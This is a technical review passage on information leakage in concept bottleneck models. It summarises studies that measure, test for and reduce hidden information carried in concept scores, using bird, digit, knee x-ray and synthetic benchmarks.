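A concept output can be right for every photograph and still carry information beyond the concept it is named for. Suppose a network must distinguish two species, A and B, that both have red wings. For "red wing", it outputs 0.95 whenever the bird is A and 0.80 whenever it is B. Both scores are above 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. If the final classifier has learned to answer A above 0.9 and B below it, task accuracy is also 100%. Since both species have red wings, something else must cause the difference in scores, perhaps the beak or the background, and a person who reads "red wing: 0.80" can't tell what it is.

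This extra information is leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where c is the yes-or-no value of the concept, ĉ is the score, y is the answer, and H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Red wings alone leave two equally likely species, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The score removes all of it, so the leakage is 1 bit. If the cut at 0.9 picked the right species only 90% of the time, the leakage would be about 0.53 bits.

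Leakage can make a correct intervention produce a wrong answer. When a birdwatcher confirms that B has red wings by setting its red-wing score to 1, the model's answer changes to A.

Thresholding replaces every score above 0.5 with 1 and every other score with 0. Both species then get a 1, so the leakage is zero and accuracy falls to 50%. The lost accuracy did not come from wing colour, and recovering it without leakage requires adding a concept on which the species differ.

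### Leakage from concepts that should be useless

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage even when a network did not train on concepts and answers together. They removed every four and five from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and trained a network to output "is a four" and "is a five" for the remaining digits, so every label was "no". They then trained another network to decide whether a digit is odd or even from the first network's two output probabilities alone. The true concept values are the same for every image, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

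The concept network was never given the odd-or-even labels. Its probabilities still varied with each image's distance from the boundary between "four" and "not four", which partly reflects what the digit looks like.

Mahinpei and colleagues also used concepts with no meaning. They drew random boundaries through the space of pixel values and labelled each image by which side it fell on. The table gives the percentage accuracy of predicting whether the digit in an image (0, 1, 6 or 7) is odd or even.

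| Random concepts | From yes-or-no values | From predicted scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
| 5 | 72.2 | 80.6 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 92.4 |

A network given the pixels reached 99% accuracy. The scores did better than the yes-or-no values every time, and the gap widened with the number of concepts. But 100 meaningless yes-or-no values still reached 78%, so high accuracy isn't evidence that the concepts are relevant, even after thresholding. The street-scene network likewise did about as well with 86 irrelevant concepts as with relevant ones.

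A missing concept makes leakage worse. In an artificial dataset with three independent yes-or-no concepts, the answer was "yes" if at least two were true. Mahinpei and colleagues jointly trained a bottleneck network with labels for only two of the concepts. It reached an AUC of 0.999, while a network given the true values of those two concepts reached 0.875. Each of the two outputs also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for a pure output. Adding an unnamed output to hold the missing concept did not reliably help, because it often represented something else.

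*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used artificial data in which the concepts carry no information about the answer. Accuracy was high when the model predicted the answer from concept scores, but fell to near 50% when it used thresholded values, as expected with uninformative concepts.

### One knee finding instead of ten

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues applied a similar test to the knee x-rays from the 2020 experiments. They trained bottlenecks with a single finding instead of ten and compared them with a model given that finding's true value. A bottleneck that carries only its named finding should do about as well as that model.

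With joint training on a single finding, the error in the arthritis grade was between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the finding. Predicting the grade from the finding's true value gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The lowest joint error, 0.44, came from a finding whose true value was among the two least informative. Joint training with all ten findings reached 0.42, only slightly lower, so the single output evidently carried the grade itself or something close to it. When the concept part was trained first, the error was at most 0.09 lower than with the true value, so joint training caused most of the leakage here.

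Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel influences an output. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. This evidence is weaker because the team suspects that saliency methods may not suit these networks, and because Mascharka and colleagues had already found similar pictures unreliable in module networks.

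### Yes-or-no concepts and an explicit side channel

In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) tried to avoid the choice between accuracy and clean concepts that thresholding seems to force. Their final classifier is trained on the true yes-or-no concept values. For a new image, the system draws 200 lists of yes-or-no values from the predicted probabilities and averages the classifier's answers. An output of 0.80 for "red wing" therefore becomes a yes in about 160 lists. The classifier never receives the 0.80 itself, so that number can't serve as a code for species B.

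The network also predicts concepts one at a time, using the earlier values for each new prediction, so it can learn that an animal with fur has no scales. The table gives results on CUB as percentages. Concept accuracy is unusually strict because all 112 attributes must be right for a prediction to count as correct.

| Input to the final classifier | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
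| Scores, independent training | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| Scores, joint training, λ = 1 | 47.7 | 75.4 |
| Scores, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Scores, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Yes-or-no values | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Yes-or-no values, predicted one at a time | 81.4 | 81.7 |

With λ at 0.01, the network almost never got the full list of attributes right, yet it named the species correctly 82% of the time. The last version came within a percentage point of the best species accuracy without using scores as codes, but its final classifier was more flexible than those in the versions with scores. Its concept accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because CUB's labels are averaged by species, so recognising the species is enough to get the whole list right.

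Correcting concepts improved the yes-or-no versions, but the jointly and sequentially trained versions with scores soon got worse. Koh and colleagues had seen accuracy on birds rise with corrections, so the harm probably depends on details of training and which value a correction inserts.

If the list of concepts is incomplete, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of up to 100 unnamed yes-or-no values. A small extra network can estimate these values from the named concepts alone, which lets a user switch the side channel off and see what the concepts achieve without it. They also define completeness:

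C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

Here I(y; c) is the information the concepts give about the answer, and I(y; c, x) is the information the concepts and the image give together. If C is 1, the image adds nothing. Corrections still worked with the side channel, though on CUB they helped less when training had included only one or two groups of attributes. An open side channel shows how much of the answer the named concepts leave unexplained, though it doesn't make the answer fully readable.

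### Concept labels don't limit what a channel holds

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training loss. The loss penalises a channel if its concept can't be predicted from it, but not for carrying other information. If any positive value means "red wing", then 3.14 and 3.27 both satisfy the loss, so the digits after the decimal point can encode the bird's size.

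Their remedy adds a penalty for such differences. With constants left out, the loss becomes

L = L_task + β · L_concept + γ · Σⱼ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²

where zⱼ is the channel's value, and the target tⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. A large γ pushes both 3.14 and 3.27 towards 3.

One test of leakage left some known properties off the concept list and measured how well the channels predict them. The score is the percentage of uncertainty about a property that the channels remove beyond what the true concepts remove. In Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes, the task was to name an object's shape, and the missing properties were the colours of the floor and wall. On CUB, about half of the attribute groups were left off.

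| Network | Shape accuracy | Leakage, Shapes3D | Species accuracy | Leakage, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 100.0 | 45.5 | 77.4 | 3.8 |
| Concept bottleneck | 100.0 | 18.1 | 77.6 | 3.8 |
| Small γ | 100.0 | 2.5 | 78.3 | 3.4 |
| Large γ | 30.1 | 0.0 | 73.5 | 2.4 |

The drop to 30.1% suggests that the listed concepts contain very little information about shape. Yet the ordinary bottleneck predicted every shape and every concept correctly. With a small γ, measured leakage almost vanished but shape accuracy stayed at 100%, so the channels must still have carried the shape. The measure missed this because it covers only the floor and wall colours. A low leakage score is therefore evidence only about the properties tested.

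The bottleneck also kept information irrelevant to the task. Its channels removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation.

### The filters behind a concept

In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue look one stage earlier, at the filters from which a network computes its concepts. They sort the filters into 16 groups with similar responses and calculate two scores. Coherence is high if the filters in a group respond to the same concept, and coverage is high if most filters relevant to a concept are in one group. The integrity score is the square root of the product of these two scores.

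On CUB, three networks had similar concept accuracy but different integrity scores. A concept bottleneck had 90.8% concept accuracy and an integrity of 0.500, based on a coherence of 0.610 and a coverage of 0.409. A network that represents each concept with a vector had slightly higher concept accuracy (91.5%) but an integrity of only 0.362. A bottleneck whose training encouraged well-separated groups had 90.6% concept accuracy and an integrity of 0.617.

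Huang and colleagues then removed the backgrounds. On the animal dataset AWA2, task accuracy fell from 75.4% to 45.2% for the ordinary bottleneck and from 75.9% to 54.2% for the version with separated groups, while concept accuracy fell by only about three points in both. The researchers also deliberately inserted wrong concept values. An answer that survives wrong values must come partly from something other than the concepts. The wrong values affected the version with separated groups more than the version with vectors.

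These results come from single training runs. A group of filters with a high integrity score could still be detecting the background that usually accompanies a concept, rather than the concept itself.

### Benchmarks with a known rule

On real photographs, nobody knows exactly how much of the answer a list of concepts should explain. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, therefore generate images from a known rule. One benchmark has 7,680 fictional robots, each defined by nine body parts, such as a round or square head. The researcher chooses the rule that makes a robot a "Glorp" or a "Drent", and can leave a part off the concept list or keep one type of foot out of the training images. When a part is left off the list, the researcher can calculate the best accuracy the remaining concepts allow, and a network that consistently does better must be using other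 information.

The other benchmark tests whether a network can tell if a completed Sudoku board is valid. Each of its 27 concepts is true if a particular row, column or block contains all nine digits, and the board is valid only if all 27 are true. A network that gets each concept wrong 1% of the time, independently, will reject about 24% of valid boards. Accuracy far above what the concept errors allow would again suggest leakage.

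Such benchmarks are useful because the standard data are poorly suited to this purpose. Skirzyński and colleagues counted 123 papers on concept bottlenecks published since 2020. Of these, 72 used CUB, whose attribute labels are noisy and partly missing.

### A defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is necessary because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a network limited to them will be too inaccurate to use. He calls leakage benign if it supplies information missing from the list and leaves each concept's own information where a correction can change it.

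To show that this is possible, he trained a network on CUB with 22 named attributes and 500 unnamed values. He added a loss term for the error in the answer when all 22 predicted attributes were replaced with their true values, which trained the final classifier to use corrected attributes. Species accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck with the same 22 attributes. Corrections still improved the answers, whereas they had little effect on a network of this kind trained without the extra term.

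The two networks also seemed to use the concepts in similar ways. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for a species were the same in both. But this comparison ignores the combined effect of hundreds of smaller weights on unnamed values. In the terms used for the older designs, those values are a side channel, so the experiment mainly supports adding an open side channel, as Havasi and colleagues did. It gives less support for accepting a "red wing" output that also encodes the beak. The 26-point gain is also a rough measure of how much the 22 names leave unexplained.

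### Tests for the designs of 2014 to 2019

These studies suggest five tests for any design whose answer depends on named values.

- **Thresholding:** Pass on only yes or no. A large loss of accuracy suggests leakage, though scores also express honest doubt, so a small loss is normal.
- **Random concepts:** Retrain with meaningless or irrelevant concepts. If accuracy holds, it says little about the named ones.
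- **Right values:** Insert true concept values. If the answers get worse, the old values carried something else.
- **Wrong values:** Insert false ones. If the answers barely change, they don't depend on the concepts.
- **Shifted data:** Change something the concept shouldn't depend on, such as the background or the camera, and measure both accuracies.

In the table, "untested" means the original papers and their follow-ups appear to report no such test. "Built in" means the final stage receives only labels or words. "Concepts only" means researchers checked the named outputs on new data but not the answers.

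| Design | Thresholding | Random concepts | Right values | Wrong values | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE (attributes) | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | New classes |
| Part-based R-CNN | Not applicable | Untested | All at once | Untested | Untested |
| Wu and colleagues' captioner | Untested | Untested | All at once | Untested | Untested |
| Tell-and-Answer | Untested | Untested | Human captions | Examples | Untested |
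| Street-scene bottleneck | Softmax only | Tested | Untested | Deletions | Concepts only |
| Bucher and colleagues' text | Built in | Untested | All at once | Examples | Untested |
| SIAM (landscapes) | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Concepts only |
| Retinal tissue map | Built in | Untested | Untested | Untested | New scanner |
| X-Caps (lung nodules) | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
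| DeepDriving | Not applicable | Untested | Untested | Untested | Concepts only |
| CAL (city driving) | Not applicable | Untested | Untested | Untested | New town |
| TbD-net (modules) | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | New colours |
| NS-VQA (scene table) | Built in | Untested | Untested | Untested | New colours |

The table leaves out designs with auxiliary supervision. For module networks, Subramanian and colleagues checked the steps directly and found many of them wrong.

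The retinal system has the strongest support, because its final stage receives only labels and still worked on a new scanner. NS-VQA's failure on new colours shows that a network can pass on only labels and still base them on the wrong evidence.

Most of the missing tests could still be run. The thresholding and random-concept tests need no new human labels, so anyone able to retrain SIAM or the captioner could run them. Inserting correct values takes more work because someone first has to label the concepts in the test images.
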